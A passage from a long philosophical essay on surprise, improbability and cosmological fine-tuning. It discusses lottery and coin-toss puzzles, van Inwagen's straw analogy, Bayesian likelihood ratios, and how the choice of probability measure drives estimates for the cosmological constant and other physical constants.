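This partitions the possible outcomes into classes. If you hold 900 of the thousand tickets, the outcomes in which you win form a class of 900, and those in which you lose form a class of 100. Ticket 822 belongs to the larger class, so its win is not surprising, even though it had only one chance in a thousand. In the Robinsons' lottery, strangers can put all the possible winners they don't know into one class, which almost certainly includes the actual winner. The Robinsons' friends have a separate class for outcomes in which someone they love wins, and that class is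 tiny. The same explanation works for Sarah's front door if it makes no difference to her which parent answers.

Laplace's definition left open why people draw the boundaries of the small class where they do. In many cases significance explains this, so it supplements the small class rather than replacing it.

Significance sorts outcomes into classes, but Baras and Na'aman think it also affects how much surprise is fitting. If you have one chance in a million of winning a dollar and the same chance of winning a million dollars, the two winning classes are equally small, but they think the larger prize should surprise you much more. They also think a class does not have to be especially small for surprise to be fitting if enough depends on it. For example, some surprise would be fitting if you bought half the tickets in a high-stakes lottery and won.

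That makes significance a poor guide to whether something other than chance was at work. Only the Nostradamus case necessarily gives us reason to change our beliefs about how the world works.

### Ninety-two heads from a fair coin

In *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, Martin Smith argues that 92 heads in a row from a coin known to be fair is not surprising. He relies on a *conjunction principle* that if two independent events are each unsurprising, then both happening is also unsurprising.

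One head is unsurprising, and so is a second. By the principle, two heads in a row are therefore unsurprising. The third toss is independent of the first two, so three heads are unsurprising as well, and after 91 such steps we conclude that 92 heads in a row are unsurprising. Smith notes that the principle follows from earlier theories of surprise by the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In Spohn's theory, for example, the degrees of disbelief in independent events add up, so if each is zero, the total is zero. Probabilities multiply instead, so with a probability of 1/2 for each head, the probability of 92 heads is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

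Smith also holds that surprise is rational only when an event needs investigation and explanation. If we know the coin is fair, there is nothing to investigate. Baras and Na'aman disagree, since they think a lottery win can deserve surprise without needing any special explanation.

They reject the conjunction principle too, because expectations do not carry over from single events to combinations of them. You can expect heads as much as tails on each toss without expecting 92 heads as much as any other result. The same is true even when we expect each event. Suppose a train is on time nine days out of ten, independently of the other days. Nobody is surprised when it is on time, but the chance of 92 punctual days in a row is only about one in 16,000, and passengers would be wrong to expect it.

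This is a strong objection to the principle, but it doesn't distinguish 92 heads from a jumbled sequence, because we shouldn't expect any particular jumbled sequence either. Baras and Na'aman therefore also need their claim that two events can be significant together when neither is significant alone. In *Pride and Prejudice*, it hardly matters that Elizabeth Bennet attends a certain ball, or that Mr Darcy does, but it matters a great deal that both do. They argue that a long run of heads can likewise be significant even though no single toss is.

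Others deny that we would still know the coin was fair. Ohene (2021), in *A Puzzle About Information, Probability and Surprise*, argues that 92 heads would defeat this knowledge, provided we had given some reasonable prior probability to being wrong. The blog post *How surprising is it to throw 92 heads in a row?* (2017) argues similarly, using a curve that shows how plausible we find each possible chance of heads. It claims that 92 heads will move the curve's peak close to 1 unless the curve is absurdly narrow.

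That is not true of every narrow curve. If our beliefs follow a normal curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the peak moves only to about 0.57. The run undermines the assumption of fairness so strongly because we rarely rule out a very different kind of coin, such as one with two heads.

Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* later connected the puzzle with how outcomes are grouped. Suppose an event should surprise us exactly when we were justified in believing it would not happen. Before a hundred fair tosses, we might be justified in ruling out every sequence, none of them, or only some, such as a hundred heads. The last option fits our reactions best, but Smith thinks it creates problems.

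More than 90% of the sequences have between 42 and 58 heads, so it seems reasonable to believe that the result will be one of them. By the same reasoning, in a lottery with one ticket for each sequence, if your sequence has 59 heads and your friend's has 58, you should believe that your ticket will lose but not that your friend's will. Smith says it would still be irrational to offer to swap, since both tickets have the same chance of winning.

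Smith also imagines finding a yellow dot on one side of every coin, sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails. One jumbled sequence of heads and tails then shows a hundred yellow dots, while a hundred heads show a jumble of dots and blank sides. The dots don't affect how the coins land. Adding more colours can make every result look unusual in some way. With four coins, Smith arranges dots in three colours so that, for any result with exactly two heads, there is a colour with either all four of its dots showing or none.

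Smith tentatively prefers to say that we can't justifiably rule out any sequence, even a hundred heads. The drawback is that before the tosses we could not justifiably believe that at least one coin would land tails, only that this was almost certain.

These arguments are a real problem for anyone who thinks a striking pattern alone justifies believing that a sequence won't come up. They are less of a problem for an account of surprise that doesn't depend on ruling anything out, since we can then say without contradiction that a hundred heads and a hundred yellow dots are equally improbable. On Baras and Na'aman's account, a person who knows about the dots could be fittingly surprised to see all hundred, while someone who had never noticed them would see only a jumble of heads and tails.

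## Whether life-permitting constants form a class that should surprise us

The constants of physics look more like a mixed sequence of heads and tails than a run of heads. Friederich notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that their values show no clear systematic pattern, so someone who saw only the list of numbers would have no reason to find it surprising. Like the coins with yellow dots, the constants are striking only to people who know something more about them, in this case that most other values would have ruled out life. Defenders and critics of the equal-improbability objection disagree about whether knowing this gives us any reason to doubt that the constants got their values by chance.

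### The shortest of a million straws

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thinks that life-permitting constants plainly form a class that should surprise us. In a 1993 book, which Bostrom quotes in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, he illustrates the opposing argument with a machine whose dials have to be set somehow. He calls this argument "one of the most annoyingly obtuse arguments in the history of philosophy" and answers it with a story.

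Van Inwagen imagines that you must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576 straws of different lengths. Unless you draw the shortest, someone will kill you before you can see that you failed. You draw, and find yourself alive and holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks you can reasonably conclude only that an unknown benefactor rigged the draw. He calls it "silly" to reply that you had to draw some straw, and that the shortest needs no more explanation than the 256,057th-shortest would have, because the two were equally improbable.

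The odds formula shows what is wrong with the silly reply. You had one chance in 1,048,576 of drawing the shortest straw in a fair draw, but you were certain to draw it if a benefactor arranged it. If you thought beforehand that the chance of such a benefactor was one in a thousand, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 that you had one. Drawing the 256,057th-shortest straw was equally improbable in a fair draw, but hardly anyone would have a motive for steering you to it.

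The formula also shows that van Inwagen is too confident. If you had put the chance of a benefactor at one in a billion, a fair draw would still be about 950 times as probable as a rigged one.

Carlson and Olsson (1998) make this their first objection to the comparison between straws and universes in *Is our existence in need of further explanation?* Bostrom accepts the objection but thinks it doesn't harm van Inwagen's case, because the story was never meant to settle the prior probability of a designer or a multiverse. That is true, but the objection weakens the comparison more than Bostrom allows. We know that people exist, can rig draws and sometimes save lives. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the origins of universes, so the story is persuasive partly because of a prior that cosmology doesn't supply.

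Carlson and Olsson also point out that we know roughly how intelligent life developed from inorganic matter, whereas van Inwagen tells us nothing about how you came to draw the shortest straw. Suppose we could trace the causes of your draw back through the previous day, and one crucial cause was that you drank exactly two pints of Guinness that night. They doubt you would still think somebody had made you drink them to save your life.

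Bostrom agrees about the Guinness, but for a different reason. Nobody could have foreseen where two pints would lead, so the prior probability that someone rigged the draw that way is negligible. He then imagines that the straws are scattered over a vast area, each at the end of its own railway track, and that all the tracks start from one station. You reached the shortest straw because you were on the track that led to it. The track never branched, so however long the journey was, a benefactor only had to put you on the right track at the start. We can know the whole causal history and still suspect rigging, provided that someone could have predicted the result. People who believe in a cosmic designer usually assume that it has enough foresight to do this.

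The Guinness example relies on a general claim that Carlson and Olsson call the "nonheredity" of surprise value: a surprising result does not make its causes surprising. They conclude that evolution explains the presence of rational beings well enough, and that the features of the universe that made evolution possible need no further explanation. The railway example suggests that this is only sometimes right. Having two pints of beer is unremarkable, but if only one track in a million leads to survival, starting on that track is just as surprising as surviving.

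Carlson and Olsson have a better case against Arnold Zuboff. He argues that each of us can justifiably conclude that our existence did not depend on one particular sperm cell reaching the egg first, since that would have been an incredible coincidence for us. But if another cell had got there first, your parents would still have had a child. You belong to a tiny class only if we single you out from all those possible children, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have aimed at you in particular. With different constants, however, the universe would usually have contained nobody at all, rather than different people.

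Their remaining objection is that nobody could have specified life as an outcome before there was any life. Bostrom's example of a sleeper who wakes only if an automaton picks the shortest straw gives us good reason to doubt that this matters. The objection is also somewhat circular, because if a designer chose the constants, somebody had specified the outcome in advance.

### An objection without the fallacy

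Van Inwagen's opponent reasons that because all settings of the constants are equally improbable on the chance hypothesis, they are all equally in need of explanation, which is a fallacy. In 2001 the philosopher M. C. Bradley tried to state the objection in a stronger form that avoids this fallacy. One way to strengthen it is to accept the points about classes and likelihood ratios but ask what reason we have to think that anything other than chance would favour a universe with life over one with thin gas.

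Bostrom sides with van Inwagen about the straws, but he shows that this demand is hard to meet by appealing to surprise. Suppose the alternative to chance is that there are many universes with different constants. By Horwich's definition, our universe then counts as surprising if we assume that this alternative makes a life-permitting universe likely and that finding one undermines the chance hypothesis.

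Suppose our universe had contained nothing but one particular pattern of electromagnetic radiation. That would have been just as improbable, and it would also count as surprising if we made the same assumptions about it that we made about life. We may well be entitled to make those assumptions about life and not about radiation, but we need a reason. The reason can't be that life is surprising and radiation isn't, since that is what we were trying to show.

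If we had such a reason, we would no longer need the notion of surprise, because we could put the probabilities straight into Bayes' theorem.

Harker likewise concludes that people who defend fine-tuning arguments have no right to attach significance to our surprise at examples of fine-tuning. On his definition, surprise reveals a failed expectation, and expectations can fail by chance. In this case, scientists had expected a much wider range of parameter values to permit life, as Fumagalli (2025) notes in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*. When they found that the range was narrow, they learned that life requires more specific values than they had thought. It takes a further argument to show that something other than chance explains why the actual values fall within that range.

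Fumagalli's argument doesn't rely on feelings of surprise. He argues that fine-tuning is far more probable if something other than chance is responsible for the constants than if chance alone is, and that we should therefore believe something else is responsible. This could be a designer, a multiverse or physical laws that nobody has yet thought of.

Stated this simply, the argument leaves out prior probabilities, though Fumagalli partly makes up for this by requiring plausible alternatives. A bigger gap is that "something other than chance" also covers laws that would have fixed the constants at values fatal to life. If an undiscovered law could just as easily have fixed any set of values, it makes a life-permitting set no more probable than chance does. Similarly, if we suspect that someone set the dial on a safe but have no idea which number they wanted, our suspicion doesn't make any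 particular number more probable. Fumagalli therefore needs alternatives that favour life-permitting values in particular.

### Why life?

One answer is that life is valuable. The philosopher John Leslie thinks we should hesitate to dismiss a fact as just how things happen to be when we can glimpse "some tidy way in which it might be explained". One explanation he considers for the constants is an ethical principle that brings things into existence because their existence is good. Richard Swinburne, who argues for a more traditional God, holds that human bodies would be very improbable without a God and not very improbable with one. On either view, the goodness of life is a reason to expect a life-permitting universe, and there is no similar reason to expect a universe of thin gas. Similarly, people who find a safe open suspect a thief because they know that safes hold valuable things.

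The value of life supports some alternatives to chance much more than others. A process that produces universes at random has no tendency to produce valuable ones, and defenders of a multiverse appeal to life for a different reason, which is that nobody would observe a universe without it. Fumagalli replies that if the value of life supports a designer, it also supports the broader claim that something other than chance was responsible. This is true, but the broader claim then gains only as much support as the designer hypothesis contributes. Fumagalli himself cites several philosophers who doubt that we can tell how likely a designer would be to make a universe like ours.

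A second answer is that we can describe the class without mentioning the actual constants. People had the concept of a living thing long before anyone measured the mass of the electron, and we could explain it to someone who knew no physics. But we can't describe "the parameter sets in which the electron is exactly as heavy as ours" without referring to the actual result. Using an independent description keeps us from fitting the class to the result. This can't be enough to make the class surprising, though, because we can also describe the constants that permit mud without mentioning their actual values.

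Critics say that we singled out life-permitting constants as a special class only after seeing the outcome. They argue that we care about life because we are alive, and that other things, if they could care, would care about other features. The philosopher of physics John Earman satirizes fine-tuning arguments by imagining mud worms who marvel that they couldn't survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently. Landsman's *The Fine-Tuning Argument* opens with the same satire.

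Fumagalli replies that we can say what makes intelligent life valuable without favouring human beings. Some creatures can explore the cosmos, make moral decisions and wonder about the meaning of their existence, and these abilities would matter just as much in Martians or very clever dolphins. He also thinks we don't need an exact definition of life, because most other parameter sets would prevent the complex chemistry that any intelligent creature would need.

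This answers the charge of favouring our own species, but it is less effective against the worry that creatures who philosophize will naturally rank philosophizing among the most valuable things in the universe. If intelligent life would be valuable even if nobody valued it, a good designer would have a reason to create it, and we may simply have recognized that reason. But if its value depends on creatures like us, we have much less reason to expect a designer who existed before any such creatures to value it as we do. The argument for a designer therefore depends partly on what value is, which we can't learn from physics.

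### A target found after the throw

Roberts (2012), in *Fine-tuning and the infrared bull's-eye*, deals differently with a target that we identify only afterwards. We can fill in the image in his title like this. A dart is sticking in a blank wall, and you think nothing of where it landed. Then you put on infrared goggles and see a tiny bull's-eye with the dart in the middle, in paint invisible to the naked eye. You discovered the target after the dart landed, but it was painted before the throw, so nobody drew it around the dart.

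Roberts argues that the standard formalization of the argument for design is flawed because it treats the existence of life as the evidence. He treats life's existence as something we already know, and the discovery that life requires fine-tuning as the evidence. In the dart analogy, we already know where the dart landed and then see how small the bull's-eye is. Roberts believes this is closer to the informal reasoning that people find persuasive and avoids all the most prominent objections to the argument. Fumagalli also takes the discovery of a narrow range as his evidence.

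The bull's-eye analogy is a good answer to part of the objection that we drew the target after the shot. A marksman who paints a target after shooting can center it on the bullet hole, wherever that is. We chose to ask which sets of constants permit life, but physics and chemistry determine the answer, so we couldn't move the boundary to include our constants if they lay outside it.

But physics also determines which parameter sets permit rubies. If many features have boundaries of this kind, the wall may be covered with infrared bull's-eyes. Suppose each bull's-eye takes up one ten-thousandth of the wall. If there is only one and the dart lands in it, we have good reason to suspect that the thrower could see the bull's-eye. If there are 5,000 that don't overlap, a dart thrown blindly will land in one of them half the time.

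### Stars, crystals and elegant laws

It is hard to say how many such targets there are for a universe. Clément Vidal, in *Artificial Cosmogenesis* (2012), argues that anyone who claims fine-tuning must first specify a "cosmic outcome" that the universe is fine-tuned for. It could be life or the formation of atomic nuclei, and we could also choose stars or stable crystals. Vidal worries that picking a specific outcome may bias us towards universes like our own, and suggests asking instead how likely a universe is to keep evolving more complex things.

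In the London Review of Books (1998), Derek Parfit considers what might make one possible reality stand out from the others. For example, its fundamental laws might be as elegant as possible, which has no obvious connection with life. Parfit adds that he has presumably overlooked other such features.

Some of these classes overlap. Life as we know it depends on stars for energy and for most of the chemical elements, so the parameter sets that permit life lie almost entirely within the class that permits stars. Counting both classes therefore covers hardly any more of the possibilities than counting the class for stars alone. Including stars could still weaken the argument for design if their class is much larger than the class for life and a designer would have been just as content with stars and no life.

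Suppose that each feature picks out one parameter set in a million, that none of these classes overlap, and that a designer would aim at one feature and be equally likely to choose any of them. The table shows how strongly a life-permitting universe would then count as evidence for this designer over chance.

| Features the designer might aim at | Probability of aiming at life | Likelihood ratio against chance |
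|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the classes together cover every possibility, so a universe of any kind would be as good a sign of a designer as ours, and ours would therefore be no evidence of one. Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer that the features are not equally important, since few people would expect a designer to care as much about crystals as about conscious creatures. But then the life-permitting class is relevant because life is valuable. Being small and easy to describe doesn't distinguish it from the class of universes with crystals.

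### When every starting point is extraordinary

*Calling for Explanation* ends by applying Schlesinger's account of improbable types to life-permitting constants. Baras mentions three types that might be relevant: universes fine-tuned for life, for the absence of chaos, or for the evolution of conscious beings. He doesn't choose between them, because all three are extraordinary if the universe could have been any way we can imagine, including empty or without laws. So the account seems to imply that our universe calls for explanation.

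Baras then argues that this doesn't help. A designer would explain the constants, but we can imagine a great many universes without a designer, and Baras sees no reason to think designed universes are a less extraordinary type than undesigned ones that permit life. A multiverse raises the same problem. There could have been one universe, or two, or a great number with the same initial conditions. A mechanism that keeps producing universes with random conditions is only one possibility among many, and would itself need explaining. Every theory must start from something extraordinary that it leaves unexplained, so this doesn't count against any particular one.

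Baras considers two ways out. The first is that God exists necessarily, as some philosophers believe, so no possible universe lacks a designer. Baras says he has never understood why we should accept this. The second is to restrict the ways the universe could have been, but he can't think of a reasonable restriction that would make our initial conditions ordinary.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that a designer or a multiverse needs no explanation itself. But it doesn't show that all the theories are on a par, since some types are far more improbable than others. Parfit speaks of fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible initial conditions allowing the complexity that life needs. If the prior probability of a designer who would ensure life were one in a billion, the designer would still be about a billion times as probable as chance. Baras can reply that nobody knows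 how to work out such a prior. He would be right, but that difficulty comes from our ignorance of the priors, and it would remain even if no theory had an extraordinary starting point.

Several philosophers simply accept the constants as a brute fact. Adolf Grünbaum points out that every explanatory theory contains something it doesn't explain, and John Norton says that some things just are the way they are. Fumagalli answers that the existence of brute facts wouldn't show that the constants are among them. He adds that it matters where we stop explaining, because scientists often make progress by reducing the number of kinds of fact they must accept without explanation. He also quotes Luke Barnes, who draws a comparison with a burglar who enters the correct 12-digit code. We would look for a better explanation than a lucky guess, which had one chance in a trillion. As with the straws, though,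 we already know of other ways burglars get codes.

Bostrom offers a separate reason to seek an explanation of the constants. Simpler theories are generally preferable, so a theory with some twenty free parameters gives physicists a reason to look for one with fewer. This reason has only an accidental connection with life, since a theory with a single constant could be simple even if the slightest change to that constant would rule out life, and a theory with fifty constants might permit life whatever their values. Physicists can therefore have good reason to look for a deeper theory even if constants that permit life are no more relevant a class than constants that permit rubies.

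### Anything with many causes looks finely tuned

Cory Juhl argued in 2006 that we should expect life to depend delicately on the constants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Juhl calls a thing *causally ramified* if its existence depends on many varied, logically independent facts. Life is causally ramified, and so is nearly everything else large enough to see. A pebble in your back yard wouldn't be there if any of countless facts about chemistry, geology and the weather had been different, but we don't infer that someone adjusted the universe to produce it.

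In 2011 Rick Bradford argued on mathematical grounds for a similar conclusion, that fine-tuning goes along with complexity and should not surprise us. According to Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Bradford used simple models and an argument about entropy to show that any complex universe must be sensitive to its parameters.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a thing can exist only if each of twenty independent parameters falls in one particular half of its range. No single parameter looks special, but the proportion of parameter sets that meet all twenty conditions is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, the same as the chance of drawing van Inwagen's shortest straw. The more conditions a thing depends on, the smaller the class of parameter sets that allow it tends to be, even if nobody tuned anything.

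Vidal objects that Bradford explains only part of what needs explaining. Bradford's argument shows why the region of parameter values compatible with a complex universe should be small, but not why the actual values fall inside it. Bradford acknowledges that the paper addresses only the region's size. Friederich draws much the same distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Juhl finds it unsurprising, given that life exists, that life depends on the constants. Leslie and van Inwagen say that if we set aside our knowledge that life exists, we should not have expected constants that permit it. Similarly, someone who understands why a lock with twenty dials is hard to open by luck may still wonder why they found it open.

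The pebble is a harder case, because the actual constants also fall within the small class that permits pebbles like that one. Fumagalli has two replies. The first is that if a monkey typed the 5,020 letters of the opening canto of Dante's *Inferno*, the result would call for explanation for the same reason as "My name is Curious George". The second is that people base fine-tuning arguments on life rather than pebbles because intelligent life has a value that pebbles lack.

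The monkey example shows that a small class can count against chance, which Juhl could accept, but it doesn't show that life is more like Dante's text than like a pebble. We know that human beings exist and admire Dante, so we know what would favour his text over other strings. To show that life is like Dante's text, Fumagalli needs his second reply, which works only if something that could affect the constants responds to value.

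Juhl's argument has an odd effect on Roberts's version of the evidence. Suppose the requirements for life are either loose, so that half of all parameter sets permit it, or strict, so that one in a million does, and that we think the two equally probable. Suppose too that a designer would ensure life in either case. Given that life exists, the probability that its requirements are strict is about one in 500,000 if chance set the constants and one half if a designer did. Discovering that they are strict therefore favours the designer by about 250,000 to 1.

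Now suppose that Juhl and Bradford have already convinced us that life is bound to be strict, and that we give the easygoing alternative a one-in-a-million chance. Discovering fine-tuning then favours the designer by only 1.5 to 1, because we were already nearly sure of it. But chance is no more credible than before, because the existence of life on its own now favours the designer by about 670,000 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 in the first case. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the designer by about a million to one in both cases. Accepting that complex things always need fine-tuning only moves the evidence from the discovery of fine-tuning to the existence of life, where it counts for nothing if our inability to observe a lifeless universe prevents us from using it.

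## How small the life-permitting class is

The smaller the class of life-permitting constants, the more strongly they count against chance. We can suppose that one set of constants in a million permits life, but the real figure is hard to work out. The electron's mass, like a gas molecule's position, could have had any value in a continuous range, so we can't count the possible values as we count the settings on a safe's dial.

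### Why counting fails

Suppose life requires some constant to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. There are infinitely many numbers both inside and outside that range, and the two infinities are the same size, because we can pair every number inside with one outside and have none left over. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, note that if we went by such counts, the probability of a life-permitting value would seem to be one, since the range contains as many numbers as the whole number line.

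To judge how small the life-permitting class is, we have to compare it with a wider range of possible values, using a measure that gives each part of that range a probability. We can't judge by the width of the life-permitting range alone, because any width becomes a large number in small enough units.

### One constant, four answers

Imagine a constant whose actual value is 1. It permits life between 0.9 and 1.1, and it could have had any value from 0.01 to 10,000. The simplest measure is uniform, which means that stretches of equal length have equal probability. The life-permitting range then has a probability of

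0.2 / 9,999.99 ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002%

This measure puts 90% of the probability on values above 1,000. Someone who has no idea even of the constant's order of magnitude may find that odd and prefer a measure that is uniform in the logarithm. It gives the same probability to each tenfold step: 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, and so on up to 10,000. The probability of a life-permitting value is now

ln(1.1/0.9) / ln(10,000/0.01) ≈ 0.0145, or about 1.5%

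That is more than 700 times the first answer. We could also write the theory in terms of the constant's square or reciprocal and use a measure that is uniform in that quantity. The last column of the table compares chance with a rival hypothesis under which a life-permitting value is certain.

| Measure uniform in | Probability of a life-permitting value | Likelihood ratio against chance |
|---|---|---|
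| The constant's square | 0.0000004% | 250 million |
| The constant | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| Its reciprocal | 0.2% | about 500 |
| Its logarithm | 1.5% | about 69 |

If the rival started out a thousand times less probable than chance, the uniform measure would make it 50 times more probable than chance, while the logarithmic measure would leave chance more than 14 times as probable as the rival. Which hypothesis ends up more probable therefore depends on the measure used for this constant. For a gas in a box, many different measures lead to the same conclusion because the macrostates are so unequal.

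The limits of the possible range matter too. If we raise the upper limit from 10,000 to a million, the uniform measure's answer falls a hundredfold, while the logarithmic one falls only from 1.5% to 1.1%. Lowering the lower limit hardly affects the uniform measure's answer, but the logarithmic measure can't be used if the range includes zero, because there are infinitely many tenfold steps between 1 and zero.

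### A range with no end

A constant has no obvious upper limit, since any number is logically possible. In 2001 Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued that this undermines fine-tuning arguments. If we divide an endless range into stretches of length 1, a uniform measure must give each stretch the same probability. These probabilities have to add up to 1, but their total is infinite if each is more than zero, however small, and zero if each is zero. Standard probability theory requires the probabilities of an endless list of separate classes to add up in this way, a rule called *countable additivity*, so no uniform probability exists on an infinite line.

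We could instead set a finite upper limit, M, on the constant's possible values and see what happens to the probability as M grows. Our invented constant then has a probability of about 0.2/M of permitting life, which shrinks towards zero. But the probability would shrink towards zero for any finite life-permitting range. If life could exist with every value from zero to ten billion, for example, the probability would be 10¹⁰/M.

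This is the problem of *coarse tuning*. If physicists found that a constant could be ten billion times larger without harming life, we would normally conclude that life doesn't depend much on it. But on an endless range with a uniform measure, a life-permitting value would be as improbable for that constant as for one that had to be right to ten decimal places. The narrowness of the life-permitting range, which first impressed people, would make no difference to the probability.

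Colyvan and colleagues add that if a life-permitting universe has probability zero, it cannot support any hypothesis, because Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero. But if a designer who would ensure life has a positive prior probability, the overall probability of life is not zero. The problem is that observing life would then reduce the probability of chance to zero, however implausible the designer was beforehand and however wide the life-permitting range.

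### Bounded ranges and uneven measures

Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question* (2020), replies that the range is finite for constants that have units, such as masses, because the theories they belong to stop working at some point. A rough calculation shows that a single particle with the *Planck mass*, about 10¹⁹ times the mass of a proton, would be a black hole. Current theories can't describe heavier particles because physicists have no accepted theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics. Barnes therefore compares life-permitting values with a range that ends at the Planck mass.

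Colyvan and colleagues consider a similar proposal and object that a deity could have chosen different laws with different limits. It is also unclear why possible values should end where our theories fail. Barnes asks only whether we should expect life if the known laws are fixed and their constants vary, and he accepts that this is a smaller question than people would like to ask. His limits are reasonable for that question.

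Some constants are pure numbers, and the theories may set no upper limit on them. Barnes says physicists expect such numbers to be roughly 1 unless they have a reason to expect otherwise, so he replaces the uniform measure with a curve that peaks at 1 and has half of its probability on each side. For example, the curve could be flat from zero to 1 and then fall off as the inverse square of the value. The total probability is 1 even though the range is infinite, and our invented constant gets a probability of about 9.5%. Coarse tuning is no longer impressive, because the range from zero to ten billion gets a probability of almost 1.

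Colyvan and colleagues object that this begs the question unless there is an independent argument for the shape of the curve. In *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017), Barnes answers that we need such a curve to test any physical theory by Bayesian methods. If the theories of physics can't justify one, he says, that is a bigger problem than fine-tuning.

This is a good argument that some measure must be acceptable, but not for any particular one. When physicists estimate a constant from precise measurements, almost any smooth probability curve leads to the same result, because the data outweigh it. But no data can correct a badly chosen curve when we ask how probable a life-permitting value was in the first place.

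Another approach is to use the probability distribution that assumes the least while meeting stated conditions. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks, 2021) does this with the principle of maximum entropy. For a positive number with a known average, the principle gives an exponential distribution. Nobody knows the average value a constant would have across possible universes, so the paper uses the average that makes life most probable. For our invented constant, that average is about 1, and the probability of a life-permitting value is 7.4%.

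Their figure is an upper limit on the probability of life. They find a very low limit in some cases for the ratio of the gravitational constant to the square of the Hubble constant (the universe's expansion rate), but not for the unevenness of matter in the early universe. A low limit is good evidence of fine-tuning if we accept this family of curves, but a high limit is little evidence either way because the true probability could be far below it.

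Fumagalli thinks we don't need exact numbers to judge that chance makes life-permitting constants much less probable than its alternatives do. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands precision, since we rightly suspect a loaded die without calculating exact probabilities. But even a rough judgement needs some idea of the measure, and in the table for the invented constant, the uncertainty spans a factor of more than three million.

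Fumagalli also suggests using *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. With these, we could assign a narrow range on an endless line a lower probability than a wide one. But both probabilities would be infinitesimal, so coarse tuning would still count against chance as much as fine tuning does.

### The cosmological constant

The best-known example of fine-tuning is the *cosmological constant*, which physicists usually treat as the energy density of empty space. A positive constant speeds up the expansion of the universe. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large it could be before it prevented matter from clumping into galaxies. As *Qualitative Analysis of Cosmological Models Using Dynamical System Perspective* (2026) explains, the energy of empty space must not dominate until galaxies have formed, so its density can't be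 much greater than the density of matter at that time. If the constant is too far below zero, the universe collapses too early.

Adams puts the upper limit from an early version of this argument at about 200 times the observed value, with everything else unchanged. For negative values, he requires the universe to last at least a billion years, which allows magnitudes up to about 100 times the observed one.

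These limits are large compared with the observed value but tiny compared with what physicists might have expected. The natural scale for the energy of empty space seems to be the *Planck density*, which is about 10¹²⁰ times the observed value. Barnes treats every value from minus to plus the Planck density as possible and sets very permissive limits for life, at 10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density in either direction. Beyond them, the universe would either collapse within a second or stop forming structures within a second, leaving only a thin gas of hydrogen and helium. With a uniform measure, the probability of a life-permitting value is then at most about 10⁻⁹⁰.

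Adams puts the probability of a life-permitting cosmological constant at about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if the measure is uniform. If the measure is uniform in the logarithm, and the constant could range from its observed value up to the Planck density, he puts the probability at one in 12 or more. He assumes that life is possible up to 10¹⁰ times the observed value, which covers ten of the 120 tenfold steps in that range.

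Barnes rejects the logarithmic measure because the constant could be zero and, as with our invented constant, the measure can't cover a range that includes zero. He adds that measures between the uniform and the logarithmic make little difference unless they are very close to logarithmic. Suppose the probability of a value below a fraction f of the maximum is f raised to a power. A power of 1 gives the uniform measure, and as the power approaches zero, the measure approaches the logarithmic one. With f = 10⁻⁹⁰, a power of 1/2 gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵, and a power of 1/10 gives one in a billion. The probability doesn't reach one in eight until the power is down to about 1/100.

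There is also a physical reason to prefer the uniform measure here. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) treats the probability as flat near zero because nothing in the underlying physics makes zero special. Any smooth curve is nearly flat over a short enough range, and the life-permitting range is extremely short. According to Adams, known and expected contributions to the energy of empty space exceed the observed total by at least 54 powers of ten, so they must cancel almost exactly. A logarithmic measure would make such near-perfect cancellation common, which is hard to justify.

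Even so, figures like 10⁻⁹⁰ require great confidence in the measure. If we are 99.9% sure of the uniform measure and give Adams's logarithmic measure the remaining 0.1%, the probability of a life-permitting value is at least 1/1,000 × 1/12, or about one in 12,000. That is still small, but it is far larger than 10⁻⁹⁰, and a designer with a prior probability of one in a million would no longer be more probable than chance.

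### Barnes and Adams on the other constants

Barnes makes similar estimates for the Higgs field, which gives particles such as electrons and quarks their masses, and for three numbers that determine the masses of the electron and the two lightest quarks. The table lists these estimates alongside those for the cosmological constant.

| What varies | Life-permitting range | Possible range and measure | Probability | Source |
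|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Within 10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density either side of zero | Minus to plus the Planck density, uniform | At most 10⁻⁹⁰ | Barnes |
| Cosmological constant | Up to 10¹⁰ times the observed value | Observed value to 10¹²⁰ times as much, logarithmic | 1/12 | Adams |
| Square of the Higgs field's strength | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻³³ of the Planck mass squared | Zero to the Planck mass squared, uniform | At most 10⁻³³ | Barnes |
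| Electron and two quark couplings | Each less than 10⁻⁴ | Mostly near 1, smaller values less probable | At most 10⁻¹³ | Barnes |

If the Higgs field were weaker than this range allows, hydrogen would be unstable, and if it were stronger, no atomic nuclei would hold together. Barnes uses a measure uniform in the square of the field's strength because quantum effects add to the square. A measure uniform in the strength itself would have given a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, some 10¹⁶ times larger. He multiplies his three estimates and concludes that the chance of a life-permitting universe is less than 10⁻¹³⁶.

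Adams and Barnes differ surprisingly little about the limits on the constants, although Adams's 2019 review seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Barnes. Adams finds that most constants could change by several powers of ten without ruling out stars and planets, and remarks that tuning a radio takes far more precision than tuning a universe. But for the mass of the down quark, Barnes allows a tenfold range and Adams a sevenfold one. Barnes also accepts work by Adams and others showing that stars can survive much larger changes in nuclear physics than physicists used to think.

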